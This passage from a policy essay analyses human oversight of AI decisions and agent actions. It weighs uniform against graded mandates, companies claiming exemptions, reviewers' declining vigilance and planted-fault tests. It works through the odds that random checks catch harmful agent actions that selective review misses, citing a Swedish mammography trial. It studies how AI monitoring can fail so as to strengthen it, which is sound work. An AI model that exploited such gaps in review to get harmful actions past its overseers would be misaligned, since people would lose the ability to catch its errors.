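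However, a company can avoid a uniform mandate by claiming to fall outside it, just as it can avoid a graded one by claiming a lower grade. Of the 26 employers that answered questions about New York's hiring law, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Having fewer categories does help, because there are fewer boundaries to argue about. But a regulator can also reduce gaming by assigning the categories itself, or by auditing a random sample of the systems that companies place in the lowest one.

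A uniform duty is easier to enforce. An inspector can see from a log whether a person approved each decision, while judging whether a company chose the right 20 actions takes expertise. But the log shows only that somebody clicked. In the opinion essay *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns that such oversight can become "procedural theater". He reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If he is right, an organisation could comply fully while its reviewers became worse at catching errors.

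Spatola wants public bodies to test whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. Such a test could be a simple duty of its own. For example, a rule might require reviewers to catch at least half of the faults that an inspector plants. An inspector can check this as easily as a log, and the company can still choose how to organise the review. The inspector would have to choose the faults, since a company could plant very easy ones.

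Selection can also miss new kinds of failure, and nobody may notice, because people don't look at the cases that contain them. The Swedish trial contains a possible hint of this. The AI-supported group had more cancers detected overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the AI didn't seem to give such cancers lower scores. They could see the difference only because the other group still had two readings for every scan.

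The usual reply is to add random checks outside the selection. In the example with the agents, selective review frees 13.3 of the original 16.7 hours, enough for a reviewer to spend ten minutes on each of 80 actions drawn at random from the other 1,980. If she again catches 60% of the harmful actions she reviews, she will catch about 2.4% of all those outside the selection.

Random checks of the unselected actions are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Suppose a new fault makes 20 of those actions harmful every day. The checks have a 38% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 91% chance within five days. If people had to approve every action, they would have a 95% chance on the first day, assuming they caught 14% of the harmful actions and each catch was independent of the others. They would do much worse if the harmful actions looked harmless at a glance. Random checks are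 also poor at ruling out rare faults. Even if they found nothing for 20 days, about six unselected actions a day could still be harmful.

Random checks let the company estimate how much the selection misses and decide whether to trust it. The company could also have a person quickly check every irreversible action, and return to full review whenever it installs a new model, until it has retested the selection.

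The schemes with the best evidence were similarly cautious. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and 342 scans that the software failed to analyze got the standard procedure. In ADAMON's intermediate-risk trials, monitors checked every patient's consent and, to look for systematic errors, all the data of one patient from a random sample at each site. These results support giving low-risk cases less review, but they are not evidence that a company can safely leave 1,900 actions a day unreviewed.
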